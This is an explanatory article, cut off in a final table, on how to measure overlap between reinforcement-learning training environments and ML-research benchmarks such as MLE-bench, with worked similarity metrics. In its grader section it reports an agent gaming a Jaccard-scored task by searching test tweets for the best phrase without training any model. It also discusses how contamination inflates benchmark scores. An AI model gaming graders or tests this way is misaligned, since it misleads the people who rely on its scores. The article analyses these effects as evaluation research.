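# Measuring similarity between reinforcement-learning training environments and ML research evaluation tasks

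## What training environments and ML research evaluations are made of

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and read the output until it finishes a task. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. Each task, together with its files, tools and scoring program, is a training environment. Developers and outside researchers measure an agent's capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of evaluation tasks with a stated scoring method. Several benchmarks now measure how well agents do machine-learning (ML) research, for example by having them train models or reproduce papers.

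Some training environments closely resemble these evaluation tasks, which affects what a score means. An agent that has practiced on a near-copy of a test task may do well on that task without being better at anything else, while one that has practiced on the same broad kind of work may have learned the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of task similarity. Most of the direct evidence comes from openly described training sets, because the largest laboratories do not publish their environments.

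### Attempt, grade, update

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps. First, the agent attempts a task. It reads the instructions, takes an action such as running a script, sees the result and picks its next action, often for many rounds. Second, a grader, which may be a program or a scoring rubric, turns the outcome into a number called the reward, typically between 0 and 1. Third, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely and those in poorly rewarded attempts less likely.

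Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the update for REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this family. Suppose a model π with weights θ makes N attempts, a₁ to a_N, at a task s. The weights then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R(s,a_i)-b(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s)$$

averaged over tasks. R is the reward and b is a baseline, for instance the reward that the model usually gets on this task. The last factor is the change in weights that would make attempt aᵢ more probable. Take four attempts with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and let the baseline be their average, 0.6. The multipliers come out as +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, so training pushes the model towards its first attempt and away from its last. GRPO, a newer algorithm that many agent developers use, likewise compares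 attempts at the same task with one another.

Earlier reinforcement learning on language models ended each episode after a single response. According to Zhang and colleagues, an episode for an agent runs over many steps, the agent sees only part of its environment's state, and designers can add small rewards for partial progress.

The formula doesn't distinguish general skills from tricks specific to one task. When an attempt scores well, the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did, whether that was holding out data to check its model, writing predictions to a particular file path, or choosing a particular pretrained network for images of tissue. How much of this helps on the next task depends on what the two tasks have in common.

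### The parts of an environment

An environment has five parts. The instructions state the goal and the form of the answer. The data and files are the material the agent works with. The tools are the actions it can take. The harness is the software that supplies those tools, runs the agent's actions and manages what the model sees at each step. The grader scores the result. Limits on time and computing power matter more in ML than in most fields, because a task may involve hours of model training.

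*Environments*, a page in the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Gym (software for building and running environments), divides an environment slightly differently, into dataset, harness, verifier and state. NVIDIA calls the grader a verifier, and "state" means whatever changes as the agent works, such as files or a database. The model is separate from the environment, so a developer can replace it without changing the environment.

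An evaluation task has the same parts as a training environment, and this is unusually clear in NeMo Gym. NVIDIA's *Benchmarks* describes a benchmark as an "evaluation-configured overlay on top of the same verifier" used in training. One of NeMo Gym's mathematics graders comes with a training dataset, OpenMathReasoning. The same grader scores answers to AIME, a mathematics competition, and to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To turn the environment into a benchmark, a developer writes a short configuration file that specifies the test problems, the script that prepares them and the number of attempts at each (32 for the 2024 AIME).

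The reward in training and the score in evaluation are then the same number. Training uses it to update the weights, while an evaluation harness, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it, runs fixed scenarios and records metrics instead. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* lists the main differences between the two uses as the split of tasks and the controls against contamination, meaning the leak of test material into training. For example, the NeMo Gym benchmark AgentArena has 433 conversation turns, which its makers held out from the data they use for reinforcement learning, so its training and test material come from the same source and are separated only by the split.

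NVIDIA's documentation shows only how one company designs its software, but academic projects have gone in the same direction. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) offers interactive ML engineering environments for both training and testing agents, and it criticizes earlier benchmarks for lacking support for training.

An environment's parts can also be changed independently. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) adapted an ML benchmark's framework to planning asteroid-mining missions. They removed every mention of training sets from the instructions, replaced the accuracy metric with an official trajectory checker, and swapped the deep-learning libraries for astrodynamics ones. The agent still drafted a solution file, got feedback and revised. Two environments can therefore match in some parts and differ completely in others, so a single yes or no on similarity will rarely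 be enough.

### The main evaluations of ML research

Del Campo and colleagues borrowed their framework from MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from 75 finished competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares each submission with the competition's human leaderboard and awards bronze, silver or gold by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with 1,000 teams or more, bronze means the top 10%. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. For those who lack the resources to run the whole set, the paper recommends the 22 competitions it rates low in complexity, where an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. Later papers, including *EurekAgent* (2026), call this subset MLE-bench Lite.

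Agents have improved quickly on it. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system's medal rate rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. The public leaderboard has since paused new submissions, partly because of a concern about fairness, according to the paper. Some systems draw on winning solutions from the web, or on experience from closely related competitions, while they solve the test. This concern is about what an agent can consult during the test, but a related task in its training may also give away part of the answer.

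RE-Bench is far smaller, with seven difficult ML research engineering tasks, each eight hours long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the evaluation organization METR, uses it to compare agents with people. The paper counts an agent's run as a success if it reached the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

In *PaperBench*, another OpenAI benchmark, the agent receives a published ML paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its results, without looking at the original code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers from a 2024 conference and worked with an author of each to break the task into a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 lowest-level requirements in total. The agent's code runs on a fresh machine, and a language model then marks each requirement as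 met or not, whereas MLE-bench grades with a formula.

Two task sets from 2026 are meant to test whether agents can invent methods. One is *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which has 140 tasks in 12 areas of ML, and a Lite version with 30 tasks. In each task, the agent may change one component, such as a training objective, but not the evaluation code. Matching the task's best human-designed method earns 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gain must hold in at least three settings.

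*NatureBench* (2026) draws its 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals. The agent gets the paper's problem and data but not its method, and tries to beat the published result. The strongest of the twelve agents tested, built on Claude Opus 4.7, beat it by the required margin on 17.8% of tasks. According to the paper's analysis, 45.5% of the agents' valid successes came from recasting a scientific question as a familiar prediction problem. If that analysis is right, training on Kaggle-style environments could plausibly raise scores on NatureBench even though they share no data.

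MLE-bench and NatureBench differ a good deal in subject, yet the five parts are easy to find in both.

| Part | MLE-bench | NatureBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The competition's own description, plus general rules | A file with the task, the metric and the output format |
| Data and files | The competition's dataset, often with a new split into training and test data | The paper's dataset, without the test answers |
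| Tools and harness | Any harness; a local server that checks the format of a submission but gives no score | A coding harness such as Claude Code, in a container with ML libraries; no web search |
| Grader | Code for the competition's metric, then the human leaderboard | A hidden script and hidden reference answers, then the published result |
| Limits | 24 hours and one GPU in the main experiments | Compute requirements recorded for each task |

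### Kinds of duplicate

The terms for copies come mostly from benchmarks of short questions, where training and test items are each a few lines of text. An exact duplicate is a training item that contains an evaluation item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate uses different words, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the evaluation item. For example, "Find the second-largest number in a list" and "Given every player's points, report the runner-up's points" share almost no words, but the same short program solves both. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define semantic duplicates in much the same way, as items equivalent in content but far apart as strings of text. They point out that standard decontamination, which removes training items that are too close to evaluation items, misses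 semantic duplicates.

A near-duplicate environment differs from an evaluation task only in its wording, names, random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or data split, so a solution to one works on the other almost unchanged. A rough test is to take a finished solution to one, correct the file paths and column names, and run it on the other. If it still works about as well, the two are near-duplicates.

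"Benchmark-like" is a much looser term. It applies to any training environment that shares at least one of five layers with a benchmark's tasks: the data, the template (the reusable structure from which a developer makes several tasks), the grader, the tools, or the genre (the kind of problem). It covers both a near-copy of a test task and a task that only belongs to the same genre, so it is nearly useless unless the person using it also names the shared layers.

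### One evaluation task and four environments

In evaluation task E, an invented example for the comparisons, the agent receives several thousand small image patches from tissue slides, each labeled as cancer or no cancer. It has to train a model and write a file with the probability of cancer for each patch in an unlabeled test set.

The grader scores this file by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of cancer patches that the model catches against the share of healthy patches that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a patch moves from strict to lenient. The AUC equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer patch a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. If two cancer patches get 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then five of the six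 possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

E has a real counterpart in one of MLE-bench's low-complexity competitions, which is on detecting cancer in tissue images and has 220,025 labeled training samples. Chan and colleagues made their own test set for it by splitting that training data again.

Now suppose that a developer trains an agent in four environments.

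Environment A uses the same images as E, but the developer has split them into new training and test sets and reworded the instructions. Benchmark makers also re-split data, as Chan and colleagues did with the original Kaggle competition.

Environment B has the same structure as E, with image patches, two possible labels, a file of probabilities and the same metric. But its 150 images are synthetic pictures of road surfaces, and the agent has to predict which ones show damage. Environments this small exist because reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and in ML engineering dataset size accounts for most of the waiting time. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) presents a method for generating synthetic tasks with 50 to 200 samples each, which cut the execution time per step more than thirteenfold. The trained agents were then tested on MLE-bench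 Lite.

Environment C is another image competition, for instance on leaf disease, with its own photographs and labels. The same scripts packaged C and E, so the folders, submission format and format checker look the same to the agent. Large collections tend to produce pairs like this because nobody packages hundreds of competitions by hand. MLE-Dojo, for example, has more than 200 tasks, according to Lyu and colleagues.

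In environment D, the agent gets a terminal and a damaged table of sales records, with dates in three formats and some duplicate rows. It must repair the table, and a set of tests checks the result. D involves no images or model training, but people who do work like E professionally spend a fair part of their week on tasks like D.

Training on any of the four could make an agent better at E, and a developer could describe any of them as practice in ML engineering. Whether that practice is legitimate is a separate question from how similar it is to the test. Which of the four are benchmark-like, and in which layers?

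## What two environments can share: data, templates, graders, tools and genre

Each of the four environments resembles task E in at least one layer, although for D the resemblance is slight. The quickest way to find the shared layers is to read both environments' instructions, open their data, go through their grader code and list their tools. This requires no similarity score, but inspection can be misleading at every layer.

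### Data

Two environments share data if the agent works with the same records in both, regardless of how the developer split them into training and test sets. A and E share data even if their test sets have no images in common.

A developer can start by comparing identifiers. Every Kaggle competition has a unique short name, so the names behind the training environments can be checked against the 75 behind MLE-bench. A match shows that the two share a competition, but a missing match doesn't rule out shared data, because the same data can circulate under another name. If the hospital behind E's slides had also released the patches under a different title, an environment made from that release would pass the name check despite containing all of E's images. To catch this, someone has to look up where each dataset came from, compare file counts and column names, and open some of the files.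 Some overlap is even harder to detect. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes samples from one common source that end up on both sides of a split, and near-identical samples that string matching doesn't catch.

An agent in environment A never sees the hidden labels, and one reward per attempt probably carries too little information for it to memorize thousands of them. But it can learn what works on these images, such as which pretrained network to use, how much to enlarge the images, and how far to trust a validation score, and most of that would also work on E.

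In the extreme case, the training environment and the evaluation task are identical. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions. When a program produced a valid submission, the reward was its score from MLE-bench's own grader. After one to three days of training per task, they sampled 128 solutions from the trained model and reported the best score on the same task. The small model got the best result on 8 of the 12 tasks and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, by 22% on average.

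Yang and colleagues' design is fine for testing whether a weak model that learns from its attempts can overtake a strong one that doesn't. But the scores don't measure skill on new competitions, which the researchers leave to future work. They even used the test grader to pick the best of 128 solutions. It would be a mistake to compare these scores with those of an agent seeing the tasks for the first time.

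Developers who want to measure skill on new competitions have to keep the test tasks out of training, and they document this unevenly. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) presents a model trained with a collection of 5,758 tasks. Of these, 2,240 come from Kaggle competitions, after the developers removed any that overlap with MLE-bench. A pipeline generated another 3,362 from Kaggle datasets, and the developers picked the remaining 156 by hand from earlier papers and benchmarks. According to the abstract, they also deduplicated the training data against all evaluation benchmarks. Comparing names can catch much of the overlap among competitions. It is much less effective for the other 3,518 tasks, since a Kaggle dataset has whatever title its uploader gave it and may contain the files of a finished competition. How much the deduplication claim assures readers about those tasks depends on how the developers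 looked for matches.

The Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory drew its ML engineering tasks from MLE-Dojo and from finished Kaggle competitions. It split the public data of the finished competitions into new training and test sets, which *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) presents as a way to reduce overfitting to any fixed benchmark. But a new split can still come from a test competition, as in environment A. The paper doesn't mention removing the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, on which the team then tested its model. The medal rate on those competitions rose from 24.2% to 43.9%, averaged over three runs. Without a list of the training competitions, an outsider can't tell whether they included some of the 22.

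The ML part of Agents-A1's training used solutions recorded from stronger models instead of reinforcement learning. If anything, this makes overlap more serious, because the model learns to reproduce whole working scripts rather than discovering them from a reward.

MLE-Dojo is a collection of Kaggle-style tasks, so it could contain some of the same competitions as MLE-bench, packaged differently. Anyone who trains on one and tests on the other should compare the two lists of competitions and publish the result.

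The data layer also includes files that surround a task but aren't part of the problem, and these alone can change scores. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company's files from real historical data and gave three agents eight office tasks to do with them. The instructions, the grader and the agents' settings stayed fixed. In half of the 192 runs, the agent could open the hundreds of files visible to the employee whose task it was. In the other half, it got only the files an expert had selected for the task, typically about nine. The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selection and 68.0% with the full set. Nearly all of the gap came from failing to find the right files, since agents that had read them did about equally well in both conditions.

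Hua and Lian also had two experts separately select files for every task. Their selections were very similar, with an average Jaccard index of 0.87 (the number of files both experts chose, divided by the number that either chose), but swapping one for the other changed the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points on average. Some of this is probably chance, as the experts had chosen identical files for three of the eight tasks. These are office tasks, not ML research, but the pass rate on an ML task could easily change in the same way if one developer had tidied its data folder and another had left in every old script and log. So even when two environments have the same instructions and grader, the inspection should cover the rest of the folder.

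### Template

Two environments share a template if a developer could turn one into the other by changing names, data or settings. For example, E becomes B if the developer replaces tissue with asphalt and cancer with damage, and cuts the number of images from several thousand to 150. The rest of the instructions can stay the same.

A practical check is to describe both tasks without their subject matter and compare the descriptions. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* introduces SandMLE, a method that includes a prompt for writing such descriptions. The prompt instructs a language model to ignore the "story" of a dataset and return an abstract summary of the data type, task type, number of samples, number of possible labels and how evenly the labels are distributed. For example, a passenger's age in a dataset on the Titanic becomes a continuous, positive variable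 with a right-skewed distribution. The summaries for E and B would both read "images, classification, two labels" and differ mainly in the number of samples.

An agent that practices on B can learn the outline of a script for E: load the images, set some aside for validation, train a classifier, and write one probability per row. On E, it has to adjust the paths and column names and choose a suitable model.

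The result of this check depends on how much detail the summary keeps, and nothing in the tasks determines the right amount. The summary "images, classification, two labels" also fits a contest to tell cats from dogs. If the summary adds image size, noise and label balance, even B may no longer match.

Two tasks can also have the same outline but need different solutions. SandMLE labels its road images with a formula involving edges, contrast and texture, so a few hand-written features might do well on 147 of them but would be of little use on tissue slides. An agent could in principle earn full reward on B with a method that fails on E.

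### Grader

The grader layer covers the metric, the submission format and any thresholds, such as medal levels. Grading code is usually short, so a person can read both versions in full.

An agent that learns the metric can raise its score without producing a better model. In the earlier AUC example, the cancer patches got 0.9 and 0.4 and the healthy ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, for an AUC of 0.83. If the agent rounds these predictions to yes or no, counting 0.5 and above as yes, the cancer patches become 1 and 0 and the healthy ones 1, 0 and 0. Two of the six pairs are then in the right order, three are ties worth half a point each, and one is in the wrong order, so the AUC falls to 3.5/6, or 0.58. An agent trained with AUC as its reward has had an incentive to stop rounding, and not rounding will help it on any task with that metric.

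Agents can also pick up bad habits from a grader. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks was to find the phrase in a tweet that expresses its sentiment, scored by the Jaccard index (this time on words). The agent ended up writing the Jaccard formula into its solution and searching the test tweets for the best phrase, without training any model. A trick like that could transfer to another task with the same grader, but it would hardly count as progress in ML research.

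Inspection misleads when graders share a name but apply different standards. In MLE-bench, a gold medal depends on how people did in the original competition. SandMLE has no human competitors for its invented tasks, so its gold threshold comes from rules and baseline models that the generator specifies. Conversely, two environments with entirely different rubrics may use the same language model as judge, and an agent could then learn what that judge tends to accept.

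### Tools

Two environments share tools when the agent can take the same actions, through the same harness and under similar limits. MLE-bench accepts any harness, so whoever runs the test can choose the one the agent trained in or one it has never used.

Comparing lists of commands is easy but can miss much of what two environments share. The Agents-A1 harness has one command for writing a complete script and another for patching an existing one. *Frontis-MA1* describes operations called Draft and Improve, which do roughly the same work, but a comparison by name would show no overlap. Frontis-MA1 deliberately uses the same operations in training and testing. Its developers train the model on Draft, Improve, Debug and Crossover (which combines two programs), and the search program that runs during the test calls the same four.

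Some of what an agent learns from its tools is mundane, such as how to format a command, where the data is and what to do when a script crashes. These habits help on nearly any task with a terminal, which is presumably why *MLExpert* (2026) starts with demonstrations from varied agent tasks before moving to ML engineering. Only a training experiment can measure how much this helps on a given benchmark.

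Time limits have a subtler effect on what an agent learns. Yang and colleagues point out that when many attempts run in parallel, fast programs finish more often and so contribute more updates to the model. If the agent picks an approach with probability p and the approach takes Δt seconds, a training period of T seconds yields roughly pT/Δt finished attempts. An approach that takes 10 seconds therefore gets ten times as many updates as an equally likely one that takes 100. On a text task about requests for free pizza, their agent settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second, even though slower methods scored higher. They cancelled this bias toward fast programs by multiplying each update by Δt.

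Two environments may offer identical commands and still train different habits. In SandMLE, each piece of code could run for up to 90 seconds during training and up to four hours during the test. A list of tools wouldn't show that difference, so the inspection should also cover time limits.

### Genre

Genre is the broadest layer. One way to identify it is to describe in a sentence what the agent submits and what makes a submission good, without mentioning the subject matter. For A, B, C and E, the agent submits predictions for unseen examples, which are judged on accuracy. For PaperBench, it submits code that reproduces a paper's results.

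Practice within a genre teaches general working habits, such as holding out data for validation, distrusting a score that looks too good, and combining several models at the end. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* describes a 12-hour run by Agents-A1 on an MLE-bench contest to detect right whale calls. The agent found that the training and test recordings differed in their patterns over time, adapted its method to this and other findings, and raised its validation AUC from 0.58 to 0.9935. Checking whether the test data resembles the training data is good practice in any prediction contest, and a benchmark of ML engineering ought to reward it. But the paper doesn't rule out that MLE-bench Lite competitions were in the agent's training pool, so a reader can't be sure that the score reflects a general habit rather than familiarity with the contest.

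Genre's weakness is that its boundaries are arbitrary. Classification and regression make up 87% of Frontis-MA1's collection, so the collection could count as almost all one genre, or forecasting sales and recognizing whales could count as different genres. A task's genre can also change with the agent's approach, as with the NatureBench successes that came from recasting a scientific question as a prediction problem. Genre is therefore useful mainly for ruling out near-duplicates, as with D and E, which differ even in genre.

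### SandMLE: 60 competitions become 848 tasks

SandMLE is the clearest public example of training environments that keep a benchmark's templates but replace its data. Developers at Meta built it from 60 MLE-bench tasks in the Medium, Hard and Dev splits and reserved the 22 Lite tasks for testing.

Language models in four roles turn each of these seed tasks into new ones. A "Data Strategist" removes the subject, proposes five industries in which data of the same form could arise, adds difficulties such as blur or typos, and specifies a hidden rule that links the inputs to the labels. A "Developer" writes a program that generates the data and computes the medal thresholds. An "MLOps Engineer" writes the grader. A "Technical Writer" adapts the seed's description to the new subject and is instructed to keep its structure and tone.

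One seed was a contest on identifying animals in photographs, with 23 classes of very unequal size. It became a task on classifying road damage from a moving vehicle. The generating program drew 147 images of road surfaces, added cracks and potholes, and blurred later frames more strongly than earlier ones. (Environment B is a simplified version of this task.)

Of 1,200 initial task designs, 912 passed checks to confirm that their code ran and their thresholds were in the right order. The developers used 848 of these tasks for training and 64 for validation. Seed tasks have about 4.09 million samples on average, compared with at most 200 in each synthetic task.

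The reward follows MLE-bench's medal levels. An attempt earns up to 0.1 for following the required response format, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median threshold, 0.2 for bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. These amounts are cumulative, so a well-formatted attempt at silver level gets 0.9.

The team trained three Qwen3 models this way, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. It also trained a comparison version of each by imitation, on solutions that Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced for the 60 real seed tasks. In the main test, the models used ReAct, the simple harness from their training, in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The medal rate rose from 13.6% to 22.7% for the 8B model, from 18.2% to 22.7% for the 14B model, and from 13.6% to 27.3% for the 30B model.

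These percentages come from only 22 tasks, so each task is worth about 4.5 percentage points. The counts are easier to judge. AIDE and AIRA, in the lower rows, are harnesses that search through many versions of a solution.

| Model and harness | Medals before training | Medals after imitation | Medals after SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ReAct | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14B, ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30B, ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
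| 14B, AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 30B, AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 14B, AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30B, AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The largest gain under ReAct is three tasks, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. If the 30B model kept its three old medals and won three new ones, and gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would be gains one time in eight. The overall pattern is stronger evidence of a real effect, since six of the seven rows improve and none gets worse. But it is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because all the rows use the same 22 tasks and several use the same trained model.

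Some of the improvement may come from making more valid submissions. The 30B model made valid submissions on 15 of the 22 tasks before training and on all 22 afterwards. Its medal rate across all tasks doubled, but its medal rate among valid submissions rose only from 20% (3 of 15) to 27% (6 of 22). The 8B model, however, won two more medals after training despite making one fewer valid submission.

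The team also tested the 14B and 30B models on 62 MLE-Dojo tasks, where an agent's score is the share of human competitors it outranks. With MLE-Dojo's own harness, the 30B model rose from 29.1 to 38.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the 14B model from 9.6 to 12.6. With AIDE, the gains were 2.7 points for the 30B model and 0.1 for the 14B model.

The imitation-trained models did far worse with MLE-Dojo's harness. The 30B version made valid submissions on only 17.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.0% before training. It had apparently learned habits that suited the harness in its demonstrations but didn't work in another. This is strong evidence that the tools layer can matter, at least for imitation. SandMLE's reinforcement learning also used a single harness but did not cause such a drop.

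SandMLE replaces the data completely. Its templates come from harder MLE-bench tasks, not the 22 used in the test. The grader keeps the seed task's metric, the submission file and the medal names. The tools match those used in training only for the ReAct results. The genre never changes, because MLE-Dojo also consists of Kaggle-style competitions. The results therefore support the claim that the skills carry over to new data and, less evenly, to new harnesses, but they can't show whether the skills carry over to another kind of ML research.

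They also don't show how much the MLE-bench templates contributed. Measuring that would take a second set of synthetic tasks, made in the same way from seeds unrelated to MLE-bench, which the paper doesn't have. The paper does test the effect of the reward. When the developers kept the 848 tasks but rewarded only correct format and gold-level results, the three models won 3, 4 and 3 medals under ReAct, the same as before training. This doesn't prove that the original reward helped because it resembled MLE-bench's medals, since any reward with intermediate steps is easier to learn from. But it shows that two training sets with identical data, templates, tools and genre can have very different effects on benchmark results.

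### Similarity and descent

The road-damage task descends from MLE-bench, meaning that someone made it from an MLE-bench competition. Descent is a fact about a task's history, so it doesn't reliably show what the task now has in common with another, although people often use it as a stand-in for similarity.

A task derived from another can end up very different from it, as the asteroid-mission task of del Campo and colleagues did from MLE-bench. Tasks with no shared origin can also end up similar. If two hospitals independently organized contests on finding cancer in image patches, the two tasks would probably share a template, a grader and a genre. An agent trained on one would be well prepared for the other, but one could not learn this from records of where the tasks came from.

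SandMLE separates training from testing by not allowing any Lite task to serve as a seed. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* describes checks that a generated task works, but none that measure how close it is to the Lite tasks. A quarter of the synthetic tasks are set in healthcare and nearly half use images, so the generator could have turned a seed about animals into a task about tissue slides, which would be closer to E than the seed was. The team could find out whether this happened by comparing its 848 tasks with the 22 Lite tasks.

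The meaning of a benchmark score depends on what the agent practiced, regardless of where the practice material came from. Records of what each environment was made from are still worth keeping, because they take developers little effort and an inspector can use them to decide which pairs of environments and test tasks to examine first. With such records, a developer who made an environment from a test task also can't claim that the resemblance is a coincidence.

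### The four environments compared with E

A differs from E only in its split and wording, so it shares every layer. B and C are harder to rank. B is closer in template and metric, while C has real photographs and the same packaging as E. Counting shared layers wouldn't show which is better practice for E, because the layers aren't equally important and often occur together (two tasks with the same template nearly always have the same genre). D shares at most a terminal with E, and only if the tester's harness provides one. That would be enough to call D benchmark-like under the loose definition.

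| Environment | Data | Template | Grader | Tools | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: E's images, split again | Same images | Same | Same metric and file format | Same | Same |
| B: synthetic road damage | Different | Same, with far fewer images | Same metric and file format | Same if the tester uses the training harness | Same |
| C: leaf disease contest | Different | Partly the same: images with labels, but perhaps more than two classes | Same file format; the metric may differ | Same folders and format checker | Same |
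| D: damaged sales table | Different | Different | Different: a set of tests | A terminal at most | Different |

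## Overlap in text, code and files

A person can compare a few pairs of environments by reading them, but 1,000 training environments and 75 evaluation tasks make 75,000 pairs. Developers therefore use programs that search for shared words, shared code or identical files. These searches take little compute, and a match is easy to verify because the program can print the shared passage. But the searches can miss two versions of the same task if the wording differs.

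### Shared words and phrases

Suppose that the main sentence of the instructions reads as follows in three of the tasks:

- E: "Predict the probability that each image patch contains cancer."
- A: "For every tissue tile, estimate how likely it is to show a tumor."
- B: "Predict the probability that each road photo shows damage."

The simplest comparison treats each sentence as a set of words and calculates the Jaccard index, which Hua and Lian used to compare file selections. For two sets X and Y, it is the shared items divided by all the items in either:

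$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

E and B each have nine different words. They share five (predict, the, probability, that, each), so 9 + 9 − 5 = 13 words appear in at least one of them, and J is 5/13, or 0.38. E and A share no words, so their J is 0, the lowest possible score, even though A is a near-copy of E that uses the same images. B, which is about roads, scores much higher because it uses the same stock phrase as E.

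The result also depends on how the program cleans the text before comparing it. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open dataset for training language models, converts everything to lowercase, deletes common words such as "the", and filters out boilerplate and exam instructions. If a program deletes "the", "that" and "each" from the sentences above, E and B are left with six words each and share two, so J drops from 0.38 to 2/10, or 0.2.

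Sets of single words ignore word order, so two long instructions in ordinary English always overlap somewhat. Most filters instead look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A text of m words has m − n + 1 of them, so E's nine-word sentence has five 5-grams. One of these, "predict the probability that each", also occurs in B. A larger n produces fewer accidental matches but misses more reworded copies. The most common choice is 13, and E's sentence is too short to contain a 13-gram.

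Some filters flag a training item if it shares even one n-gram with a test item. Others compute containment, the fraction of the test item's n-grams that also occur in the training item:

$$C(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X|}$$

X is the set of n-grams from the test item, and Y is the set from the training item. For the 5-grams of E and B, containment is 1/5 and J is 1/9. The two measures differ more when the texts have very different lengths. If a 1,000-word instruction includes a 100-word test question, all 88 of the question's 13-grams occur in the instruction, so containment is 1. But the instruction has 988 13-grams, so J is about 0.09. Containment is therefore better for finding a short test item inside a long document.

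MLE-bench provides a calibration pair, two tasks whose true relation is known. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions by hand to make them harder to recognize. They removed the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle and any text that an agent didn't strictly need. In the example they print, on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, the rewrite drops the background on chemistry, the prizes and the deadlines but keeps most of the sentences about the data files word for word. A 13-gram search would therefore still find this pair, although it could miss a more thorough rewrite. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones, so the two versions were apparently the same tasks to the agent.

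Exact comparison becomes slow for collections with millions of documents. MinHash is a method that reduces each set to a short list of numbers from which a program can estimate J:

1. A hash function turns every item in the set into a number. The number looks random, but the same item always gets the same one.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with k different hash functions, which leaves k minima for each text.
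4. To compare two texts, it counts how many of their k minima agree and divides by k.

This works because, for each hash function h,

$$P\big[\min h(X)=\min h(Y)\big]=J(X,Y)$$

Each of the 13 words in E and B is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two texts have the same minimum exactly when that word is one of the five they share, which happens with probability 5/13. The estimate has a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k), which is about 0.04 for this pair with 128 hash functions. That is accurate enough to pick out candidates. For 1,000 environments, a computer can calculate J exactly instead.

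### Files and code

A developer can also hash whole files with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file's contents into a short code. Identical files always get the same code, and it is practically never shared by a different file. The natural score is again containment, which here is the fraction of the evaluation task's data files whose hashes also occur in the training environment.

Environment A would score close to 1 on this measure if both environments contain all the images, because moving an image from a training folder to a test folder or renaming it doesn't change its hash. But saving the image in another format or resizing it by one pixel changes the hash. Hashing the pixel values instead of the file would handle a change of format, but not a change in size. For tables, a program can hash each row separately, which also finds partial copies.

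Code needs different treatment, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. One solution is winnowing, which gives each file a set of fingerprints:

1. The program splits the code into tokens, such as names, operators and brackets. It drops comments and spacing and replaces every variable name with the same placeholder.
2. It hashes every run of k tokens.
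3. It slides a window over the resulting hashes, w at a time, and keeps the smallest in each window. These are the fingerprints.

The similarity of two files is then the fraction of fingerprints they share. Two files that share a run of at least w + k − 1 tokens always share a fingerprint. With k = 23 and w = 10, for example, winnowing detects every shared run of 32 tokens or more.

A program can also compare syntax trees, which represent how the parts of code fit together. The lines "auc = score(labels, preds)" and "result = score(y, p)" have only one name in common, but their trees are the same because each line assigns a name to the result of calling a function on two inputs. If X and Y are the sets of small subtrees in two programs, J is calculated as before. Reordering the functions in a file breaks up long runs of tokens but leaves small subtrees intact.

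Each measure suits some parts of an environment and is of no use for others.

| Part | Suitable measures | Changes that hide a match |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | n-grams, containment, Jaccard, MinHash | Rewording or translation |
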